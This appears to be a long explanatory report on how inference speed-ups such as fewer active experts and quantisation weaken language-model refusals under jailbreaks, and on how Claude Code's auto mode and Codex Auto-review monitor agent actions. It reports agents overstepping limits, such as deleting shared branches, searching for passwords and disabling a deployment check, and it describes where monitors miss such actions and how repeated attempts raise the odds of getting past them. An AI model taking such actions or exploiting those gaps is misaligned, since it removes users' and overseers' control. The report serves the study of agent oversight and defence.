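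Removing more experts led to more harmful replies. With half its experts, OLMoE gave harmful replies to 60.2% of the requests. Top-p routing, which adds experts until their combined weight reaches a threshold, raised the rate of harmful replies on Qwen1.5-MoE by 30.1 points, though it also lowered the GSM8K score by 7.9 points, which an operator would probably notice. Another method, which skips experts whose weight is small compared with the top expert's, did not significantly raise the rate at about the same number of experts.

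The router's weights are part of the explanation. If the router gives four experts weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, dropping the last expert reduces the total from 0.65 to 0.6, so the experts contribute less to the layer's output. Some models, but not all, scale the remaining weights back up to a fixed total.

All five models without this rescaling gave significantly more harmful replies under the jailbreak at some setting, though two did so only with fewer experts than the table shows. Of the four models that rescale, only Qwen3-30B became significantly more harmful, and only with two active experts instead of eight, when its accuracy had collapsed. Rescaling does not fully prevent this, because harmful replies still rose on Qwen1.5-MoE when the researchers removed experts but restored the total weight. Ling-lite-1.5, which rescales, became 6.8 points more harmful under a different jailbreak.

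### Why the first few tokens matter

Each token a model generates depends on the tokens before it, so a reply that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. On Qwen1.5-MoE, 101 replies changed from safe to harmful when the researchers removed experts, and 92 of them differed from the original model's reply at the first token.

The researchers then used fewer experts only for the prompt and the first token, and let the original model write the rest. This reproduced 91% of the rise in harmful replies on Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% on OLMoE, so most of the rise on these models comes from using fewer experts at this early stage.

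Refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones much as a linear probe does. Removing experts moved the activations at the end of the prompt towards the harmless side. Reversing this shift removed 97% of the rise caused at the first token on Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% on OLMoE. Changes along random directions had no such effect.

The same shift might cause errors in a safety probe that reads these activations. The researchers didn't test this, but an operator who changes the number of experts should retest any such probe. A separate filter has its own weights, so the change doesn't affect how it classifies a given text.

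### Using all the experts at the start

SafeStart uses the usual number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, then a smaller number for the rest. On Qwen1.5-MoE, 95.6% of the generated tokens still ran with fewer experts. The researchers added the method to vLLM with about 160 lines of code and did not retrain the models.

They first tested it on the original 472 requests, then on 889 new ones not used to design the method. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for fewer experts throughout and the second is for SafeStart.

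| Model | Rise in harmful replies, original requests (points) | Rise in harmful replies, new requests (points) | Gain in decoding speed, batch of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 18.4 → −0.6 | 21.4 → 0.6 | 15.8% → 15.9% |
| OLMoE | 9.5 → 1.3 | 10.3 → 0.8 | 16.0% → 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.6 → 0.6 | 5.8 → 2.6 | 27.4% → 23.4% |

SafeStart removed nearly all the added harm on the first two models and kept at least 85% of the speed gain on all three. On the new requests, it removed only 56% of the added harm on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and the researchers could not rule out a remaining rise above their preset limit of 3 points.

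An operator could use SafeStart to remove more experts. With half the experts, the three models decoded 38% to 44% faster than normal, and harmful replies rose by at most 0.6 points on the original requests and 3.9 on the new ones. The models' GSM8K scores were still about 3 to 5 points below normal.

When requests reach a server at random times, SafeStart can keep a smaller share of the speed gain. On Qwen1.5-MoE, it kept 60% to 65% of the improvement in time per token at one to four requests a second. Using fewer experts throughout also shortens the wait for the first token by 3% to 6%, but SafeStart loses this benefit.

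Protecting eight tokens is a compromise between speed and safety. Protecting only the first token kept 95% to 97% of the speed gain but removed less of the rise on the new requests (81%, compared with 90% for eight tokens). Protecting 32 tokens kept 77% to 82% of the speed gain.

SafeStart fails when the tokens that determine whether the model helps come after the protected ones. Under a jailbreak that controls how the reply begins, Ling-lite-1.5's rate of harmful replies was 12.5 points higher with SafeStart than with all its experts. Using fewer experts throughout raised the rate by 6.8 points. Protecting 32 tokens reduced SafeStart's increase to 1.5 points. The researchers didn't test SafeStart against attackers who design prompts to get around it.

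For very large batches, it would be simpler to leave the number of experts unchanged, because removing experts saves little time and risks weaker refusals. At a batch size of 128, it saved at most 3.9% of decoding time on the three models in the table above.

### Fewer bits and pruned weights

Quantisation, another common way to make a model cheaper, stores its numbers in fewer bits. The effect on safety varies widely. Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* and found that storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 left the attack success rate unchanged or lower on seven. The clearest harm was to SmolLM3-3B, the model with the weakest safety training, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

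Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found more damage in a study of 51 combinations of model and storage format. In ten, text quality improved or fell only slightly, while the refusal rate dropped by 11 to 68 points. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. The 5-, 6- and 8-bit versions of a third family of formats, GGUF, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points.

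The studies disagree even about AWQ, which both used. This may be because they measured different things. A reply that neither refuses nor gives usable help lowers the refusal rate but doesn't count as a successful attack. Kadadekar also tested only small models, and the largest losses were on two of the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-2. Neither study gives much evidence about frontier models.

Potraghloo and colleagues also tested a 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE. It lost more accuracy than the version with fewer active experts, but under the jailbreak that discourages refusal, its rate of harmful replies was 8.5 points lower than the original model's. An operator therefore can't infer how one speed-up will affect safety from the effect of another, even on the same model.

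Operators can also quantise the KV cache without quantising the weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven models with up to 72 billion parameters. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B answered 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. They explain that refusal depends on a few directions in the activations, while perplexity reflects all of them.

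No number of cache bits was safe for every model. Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all its refusals with a 3-bit cache but lost 91.8% of them with a 2-bit cache. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% with one of vLLM's 8-bit cache formats and 7.1% with another, so formats with the same number of bits can affect refusals differently.

Pruning skips or removes part of a model's weights. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) compares an ordinary method, which chooses the parts to skip as the model runs, with one that protects the parts important for safety. With a fifth of Llama-2-7B-chat pruned, the ordinary method raised the model's toxicity score to 0.044, while the protective method kept it near the original 0.0075. At higher levels of pruning, the score fell again, possibly because the text had become less coherent, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a safer model.

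Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, a study of 50 quantised models, found that up to 21% of individual answers switched between biased and unbiased while the overall scores stayed the same. Similarly, Qwen1.5-MoE's rate of harmful replies to plain requests stayed at 7.6% with fewer active experts, but the verdict changed on 28 requests, compared with 9 when the researchers reran the original model.

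### Testing the configuration that users get

Operators should rerun safety tests on the exact configuration they serve, including the number of active experts, the precision of the weights and cache, and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Prasad and Pal found that raising the temperature was a larger risk than quantisation, because it made vulnerable models much less consistent about whether to refuse. Kadadekar recommends requiring both quality and safety tests for every compressed model, even if it scores well on quality.

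An automated test takes little time on small models. Potraghloo and colleagues typically needed 29 to 48 minutes on one graphics card to generate and judge replies for five runs of a model, or about 6 to 10 minutes per run of 1,416 requests. At this rate, testing 161 configurations, as many as Prasad and Pal tested, would take 16 to 26 hours. Xu and colleagues needed about 35 minutes of GPU time to diagnose a model's problem with cache quantisation and choose a remedy, which recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals. Larger models would need more hardware.

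Such a test has limited precision. When Potraghloo and colleagues reran seven unchanged models with the requests in a different order, the share of harmful replies changed by as much as 2.75 percentage points. An operator who wants to detect smaller changes needs more requests or repeated runs.

Some speed-ups also make tests harder to reproduce because they share experts among all the requests in a batch, so one user's reply can depend on what other users are asking. An operator testing such a system has to run the harmful requests alongside realistic traffic.

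Automated tests mostly reuse known attacks, so they can miss weaknesses that human testers would find. Red-teaming on the scale Anthropic used for its weapons filter can find some of these weaknesses, but no operator could repeat it for every settings change. A practical compromise is to run the automated test after every change and save red-teaming for the configurations that will serve the most users or carry the greatest risk.

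## Approving an agent's actions: Claude Code's auto mode

Most of the checks described so far use only machine time. Asking a person to approve each of an agent's risky steps also uses human attention, which a developer can't rent more of as traffic grows. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running most commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic explained how it had built auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks these actions instead. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

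### Approval by habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, so they don't approve everything, though many of those rejections may have had nothing to do with safety.

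Many users also avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Some rules allowed any command. Many more allowed any code in a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

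Research outside Anthropic supports the idea that people approve out of habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The study found that the change followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, which suggests that it wasn't simply due to better agents. Over the same period, approval of code written by people fell in the same projects.

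Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. This is a problem for any tool that learns which actions to allow from past approvals, since users might have given some of those approvals without thinking.

Approval prompts can omit information users need to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run.

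*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a guard that sends a person five hundred actions a day to approve can be less safe than one that sends five, because the reviewer tires and starts approving everything. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not an experiment with people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that having people approve every action is already showing strain, and that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause approval fatigue deliberately.

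### Which actions the classifier checks

Auto mode saves the most time by not checking everything. It sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run immediately. So do commands that the user has specifically allowed.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because version control keeps the old text and the user can review the changes later.
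3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes outside the project.

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside the user's broadest permission rules, such as one that allows all Python commands, because they would let the commands that could do the most damage bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, still apply.

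The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or most of what its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that Claude couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It removed most tool results because web pages and files can contain hostile instructions. If a file contained instructions to send passwords to an outside address and Claude tried to follow them, the classifier would see Claude trying to send passwords somewhere the user had never mentioned, without seeing the instructions.

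As a result, if Claude cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up the ID or made it up. When Anthropic also gave the classifier Claude's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a set of real dangerous actions. A version that read only the actions missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

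Claude itself still reads the tool results, so a separate probe scans them first and adds a warning if they seem to contain an attack. When work is delegated, a subagent receives the main agent's instructions where a user's request would normally appear, so any action that follows them looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task when the main agent hands it over and the subagent's work when it reports back.

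### Deciding what the user has authorised

Under the classifier's instructions, anything Claude decides to do by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). Claude listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode is meant to block this command because the deletion was irreversible and the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer.

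Anthropic calls such actions overeager, because Claude understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. Its other examples include searching a computer for a password after a login fails, and repeating a failed deployment with the safety check turned off. These actions are hard to catch because they look like sensible problem-solving. More than twenty default rules cover the main dangers, such as irreversible deletion, sending data outside the organisation and weakening security.

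### One token first, reasoning only when needed

The classifier is a two-stage cascade that uses the same model in both stages, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March. It saves computation by having the model write less in the first stage, whereas most cascades run a smaller model first. In the first stage, the model outputs yes or no as a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the model reasons about the case in the second stage before deciding.

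Like Claude's self-assessment, the second stage reuses the KV cache. Its prompt is identical to the first stage's prompt until the final instruction, so the model only has to process that instruction and write its reasoning. Putting the instruction at the beginning would have made the cache useless, because the stored results for each token depend on all the tokens before it.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

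| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage clears about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases some of the dangerous actions that the one-token stage caught. The share of overeager actions it releases is

(17 − 6.6) / (100 − 6.6) = 11%

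For the synthetic data leaks, the same calculation gives 4%.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If 100 of every 100,000 checked actions were dangerous, the one-token stage alone would stop 93 of them and block about 8,500 harmless actions. Both stages together would stop 83 and block about 400 harmless actions. Using only the one-token stage would therefore cause about 800 extra false alarms for each extra dangerous action stopped. With that many false alarms, users would probably turn auto mode off and lose its protection entirely.

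The miss rates are much less certain than the false alarm rates. A rate of 17% means about 9 misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 6.6% rate may be too low, because Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the one-token stage. All 52 also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

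In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) had not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. This kind of error may be why reasoning raises the miss rate, since longer reasoning gives the classifier more chances to mistake something for consent. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to prevent these errors, but every version did more harm than good.

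Anthropic has since tightened the standard for approval. According to its current documentation, *permission modes*, a user must name the branch to allow a force-push, and saying only "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block. Approval normally covers one action, not later ones like it. Anthropic has not published a new miss rate for overeager actions, so it's unclear how much this helped.

A command can also do more than its wording suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool replaced source code with a comment. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The researchers built an approver that first runs the command in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment) and reads a short report of what changed. It blocked both commands, and the agent then found a safe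 way to finish each task.

### A block sends the agent back to work

In a chat, a false alarm usually blocks one answer. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 250 harmless checked actions would have a 63% chance of at least one false block if the errors were independent. If every block ended the session, many long tasks would be cut short.

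Auto mode therefore tells Claude why it blocked an action and instructs it to find a safer way without trying to get around the restriction. Anthropic says Claude usually finds one, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

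Letting the agent continue is risky because each new attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If Claude kept trying to achieve the same dangerous result, and each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Auto mode limits this risk by handing control back to the user after 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in total. With three attempts, the chance would be 43%. Both percentages are probably too high, since the classifier would tend to judge similar attempts the same way.

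If false alarms were independent, the limits would rarely interrupt anyone. Three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three harmless actions, and reaching 20 would take an average of 5,000 harmless actions. But according to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. A company can reduce these blocks by listing the servers and code repositories it trusts.

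Unattended sessions have no user to ask. In March, auto mode ended such a session when it reached a limit. Now auto mode refuses the action and Claude keeps working, so the limits no longer stop an agent that keeps trying. If the server that reviews actions fails to return a verdict, auto mode blocks the action, whereas Azure's filter lets unchecked text through.

### A test with 1,053 people

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

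| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. They blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, though people with longer sessions may have differed in other ways. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so asking less often would not be enough to make people good reviewers. They may also need prompts that explain what a command will do.

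The setting was artificial. The testers had no stake in the code, and someone working on their own company's database would probably read more carefully. But people who use Claude Code every day see far more prompts than the testers did. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which favors auto mode, because its typical mistake is to misjudge whether the user consented. The comparison covers only misses, since Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked during the study.

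Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and customers use it more when the agent can work for hours without stopping. Still, the gap is too large for these weaknesses to explain all of it. The study gives good evidence that auto mode beats a typical person clicking through prompts, but not that it beats a careful one. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

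### Harm and output in real use

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other level of severity.

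These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the gap could arise without any difference in safety. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The systems might flag more auto mode sessions if, for example, they tended to flag sessions in which auto mode had blocked something.

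Users also choose different modes for different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more work where a mistake can cause serious harm. The field comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment, in which both reviewers judged the same commands.

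The same problem affects the figures for output. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, auto mode users submit about 25% more pull requests. Developers who adopted auto mode early may already have been the heaviest users of Claude Code, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their quality. Vorwerck also reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. This is a more direct effect of removing the prompts, but it doesn't show how much additional useful work gets done.

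About 10% of Gusto's sessions included a block, which the company takes as evidence that the classifier is useful. We can't tell whether it is without knowing how many of the blocks were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a company whose sessions averaged 26 checked actions would see a block in about 10% of sessions even if no action was dangerous.

### Tests against attackers

Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the user's project, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

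In another test that Anthropic commissioned, the company Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with no permission checks, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection, and the test provides little evidence of how well the classifier works. According to Convective's *Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?*, a security blog has since reported a successful attack on auto mode.

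Anthropic also limits what the classifier can approve. It is never supposed to allow an action that sends a company's code or secrets outside the company, even if the user asks for it. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The delay and who pays for it

Each check adds a trip to the server before a command can run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says only that this may have a small impact on cost and delay. For a rough comparison, the approver in *Shall We Approve?*, a different system, took a median of 3.2 seconds. At that speed, 50 checked commands would add 2 minutes 40 seconds to a session. Auto mode's one-token answers are probably faster. Waiting for approval from a person who has left the desk could delay the agent for much longer.

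At first, customers paid for the tokens the classifier used. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging people on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscriptions for these tokens, a week before it began making auto mode their default. In September it moved business customers and programmers who use its API to a classifier that runs on its servers, also without charge (Anthropic, 2026). So Anthropic now bears most of the direct cost, though it could recover some through its general prices.

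Some customers on business and API accounts still pay for safety checks. If the server can't review a session, for instance because a company's own gateway removes the request for a review, Claude Code may fall back on separate classifier calls, which count towards the customer's usage.

The change also ended Claude Code's separate requests to the classifier. The server now reviews actions as part of the ordinary requests to the model. Four days after the change for business customers, Anthropic extended the server's review to shell commands that only read files or run in a sandbox. More actions therefore wait for a verdict now, although customers no longer pay for each check.

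### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox. Codex can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands inside it without asking. Only a request to go beyond those limits, such as connecting to the internet, needs approval. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides on these requests instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example from OpenAI's own use:

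| Out of 10,000 actions | Number |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, Codex would have stopped 720 times instead of 3. OpenAI says the reduction is generally about 200-fold. Most of it comes from the sandbox. Anthropic also offers a sandbox, but considers it harder to maintain because every new tool needs its own settings and anything that uses the network breaks the isolation.

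Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. This isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 83%, because Anthropic used only 52 actions, all of them real. In the test by Trajectory Labs, Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, stopping about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This effect was clearer than the test could show for auto mode. OpenAI released a newer version shortly before Anthropic published these results.

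Like auto mode, Auto-review gives a reason when it denies a request, and Codex recovers after a denial more than half the time. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it interrupts Codex after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The two companies disagree about what a reviewer should read. OpenAI's reviewer sees tool results and the messages Codex has shown the user, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. This context can help the reviewer trace where a file name or job number came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to any hostile text in the tool results.

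Auto-review does not check what Codex does inside the sandbox, so its protection depends on how the user has set the sandbox's limits. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox, and many Claude Code users had taken the same shortcut. Auto mode suspends such rules, whereas OpenAI advises users to replace them with narrower ones.

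## Tuning safety with cost or one after the other: what experiments show

Auto mode and Auto-review differ in their models, rules and sandboxes, so comparing them can't show whether it is better to plan for safety and cost together or one after the other. Anthropic's staged redesign of its classifiers can't show this either, because nobody built a jointly planned version to compare it with. A fair test would require building the same system both ways. A few experiments come close by using software to search through many versions of a system under different rules.

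### Dominated choices and the Pareto frontier

Suppose a team can check requests in three ways, with these invented figures:

| Configuration | Harmful requests missed | Delay | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: small filter | 12% | 50 ms | $20 |
| B: medium filter | 4% | 80 ms | $30 |
| C: small filter and a second check | 5% | 150 ms | $60 |

One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. B dominates C because it misses less, responds faster and costs less. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both are on the Pareto frontier, the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates.

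A team that optimised speed first would choose A and discard B. If it later decided that 12% was too many misses and added a second check, it would end up with C, which is worse than B in every respect. It could still recover by replacing the filter.

Real comparisons can also have few settings on the frontier. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for agents, compares eight settings on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless tasks. Only two are on the frontier: no guard, which scores 18.8% for safety and 94.2% for usefulness, and DreamGuard, which scores 72.9% and 90.4%. The next safest guard was equally useful and did worse on only three unsafe tasks, so a larger test might reverse their order. Including delay or cost might also put other guards on the frontier.

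### MoMHa: joint search against two phases

Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, searched for better versions of a harness, the software around a model that writes its prompts, decides how often to call it and interprets its answers. Claude Code wrote each new version, tested it on 50 examples, read the results and tried again, usually about 100 times for each type of task. The joint search kept a new version only if it improved

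reward = accuracy + safety − token price × tokens

The two-phase search first improved accuracy while also counting safety, then cut tokens without letting accuracy fall by more than two points. The researchers tested the resulting harnesses on 12 models and 10 types of task, seven for ability and three for safety. The safety tasks included requests that are dangerous only for some users, such as buying tequila for someone with hepatitis. Half of the safety score was for refusing such requests and half for helping ordinary users with similar ones.

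In the table, scores run from 0 to 1, and one point is 0.01.

| Search | Ability | Safety | Overall | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.539 | 0.781 | 0.611 | 572 |
| Accuracy first, then tokens | 0.520 | 0.735 | 0.584 | 667 |
| Joint, without safety instructions | 0.528 | 0.716 | 0.584 | 620 |
| Accuracy and safety, with no token price | 0.512 | 0.748 | 0.583 | 641 |

Joint search scored 2.7 points higher than the two-phase search and used 95 (14%) fewer tokens per example. About half of the gain in score came from the three safety tasks. The joint search also used fewer tokens to test its candidates (9.2 million versus 11.0 million), so more testing doesn't explain its advantage.

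Fact-checking shows how the order of tuning can matter. In sequential tuning, the first phase chose a harness that called the model twice and used about 1,483 tokens. The second phase could shorten this harness but not replace it. Joint search found a harness that usually needed only one call and used about 536 tokens.

Both searches counted safety from the start, and only the token saving came late, so this experiment does not test what happens when a developer adds safety last. One appendix describes safety as the second phase, but the paper's step-by-step account of the search puts tokens second.

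The 2.7-point gap is also uncertain. For the same ten types of task, the paper's task-by-task results give a gap of only 0.7 points. Across all 17 types, including seven public benchmarks, the gap is 1.5 points, but the two averages are practically equal without one mathematics benchmark, where joint search scored 78.5% and two-phase search 52.7%. The error bars reflect differences between models and test questions but not between repeated searches, and a second search might find different harnesses. These results are modest evidence for joint search.

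### How the instructions and weights affected the result

Removing the safety instructions that Claude Code received for each type of task lowered the safety score from 0.781 to 0.716 and barely changed ability. This result shows that safety guidance helped the search, but the reward still included safety, so we can't tell from it what would happen if the search ignored safety altogether.

The guidance didn't help on every task. When Mukherjee and Tanjim removed both the safety instructions and the suggested strategies for one safety task, a score combining accuracy, safety and token use rose from 0.712 to 0.855. Without the guidance, the search found a more cautious approach, which the instructions may have kept it from finding earlier.

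The token penalty also matters, and the paper gives two values for it, under which saving 1,000 tokens is worth either one point of accuracy or ten. On a task of finding names in text, joint search scored 56.2%, against 69.1% for the search with no token penalty. Mukherjee and Tanjim attribute the loss to the penalty, which favoured a single call over a separate search for each type of name, and estimate that this change saves 800 to 1,600 tokens. That saving is worth at most 1.6 points at the lower value, far too little to justify the 12.9-point loss, but 8 to 16 points at the higher one. The search may therefore have used the higher value, or the loss may not have shown up on the one model it used for testing.

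The researchers also ranked the finished harnesses under eight scoring formulas. Joint search came first under all eight on the ten original task types, and between first and third on the public benchmarks. The result therefore doesn't depend on one formula for the final score. However, the researchers didn't repeat the search for each formula, so the rankings don't show what it would have found with other weights.

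### Tuning prompts and filters automatically

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tuned the checks around an open model, Mistral-7B, without changing the model. Four safety instructions could each be on or off, and a harmfulness classifier had three modes, which gives 2⁴ × 3 = 48 configurations. Each faced 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. The automatic search tried to minimise

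score = 0.4 × malware successes + 0.4 × jailbreak successes + 0.1 × harmless prompts with replies flagged as harmful + 0.1 × delay

after putting the four quantities on a common scale.

| Configuration | Malware requests that succeeded | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless prompts with flagged replies | Time per malware request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 48% | 98% | 42% | 8.7 s |
| Filter, "mild" | 44% | 90% | 22% | 8.6 s |
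| Filter, "strict" | 38% | 90% | 32% | 8.4 s |
| All four instructions and "mild" filter | 40% | 90% | 22% | 7.8 s |

The filter added about 0.1 seconds to replies that took 7 to 9 seconds, and the version with all four instructions was faster than the version with no checks, perhaps because refusals are short. Safety and speed hardly conflicted in this study, so it provides little evidence about how to trade one for the other.

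The attack figures are also weak evidence. "Strict" replaced only replies with a harm score of at least 0.8, while "mild" replaced everything from 0.5 up, so "strict" blocked less. Its malware figure was lower by three prompts out of 50. The same classifier was both filter and judge, and it read the prompt together with the reply. If it judged at 0.5 too, the mild filter had already replaced every reply that would count as harmful. The remaining "successes" would then be refusals that the classifier wrongly scored as harmful because the prompt was harmful.

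The study shows that automatic tuning can reduce the amount of testing needed. Optuna, a standard optimisation program, tried 24 configurations on 10 prompts of each kind, then retested the best five on the full sets. It matched the best results of the exhaustive search with about 1,470 prompts instead of 7,200.

### Weighted sums and fixed safety floors

A weighted sum lets a gain in speed offset a loss of safety. If each quantity in Abdulkadir's score runs from 0 to 1, going from the slowest configuration to the fastest adds 0.1 to the score. Stopping 25 more malware requests in every 100 adds the same amount, and few developers would knowingly give up that much safety for that gain in speed.

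Weighted sums can also miss good compromises. Suppose three configurations have miss and cost scores of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0), where lower is better. None beats another on both scores. Whatever the weights, the middle configuration has a weighted average of 6 and at least one of the extremes has 5 or less, so a team using weighted sums will never pick the middle one. A team that instead looks for the lowest cost with a miss score of at most 6 will pick it.

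With a fixed safety floor of this kind, designers set a maximum miss rate and optimise everything else within it. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, applied this approach to guards made by prompting a general model with what to block. They maximised the share of harmless requests allowed while requiring 90% confidence that the share of attacks missed stayed under a limit of 10%, 20% or 30%.

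The experiment compared two methods, CPS and CRISP. CPS writes 20 prompts with an ordinary optimiser, which aims for good average performance, then tests which ones meet the safety limit. CRISP uses the results of the safety test to write the next prompt. This comparison comes closer than MoMHa to testing what happens when safety is added last, though it covers only a filter's prompt and leaves out delay and cost.

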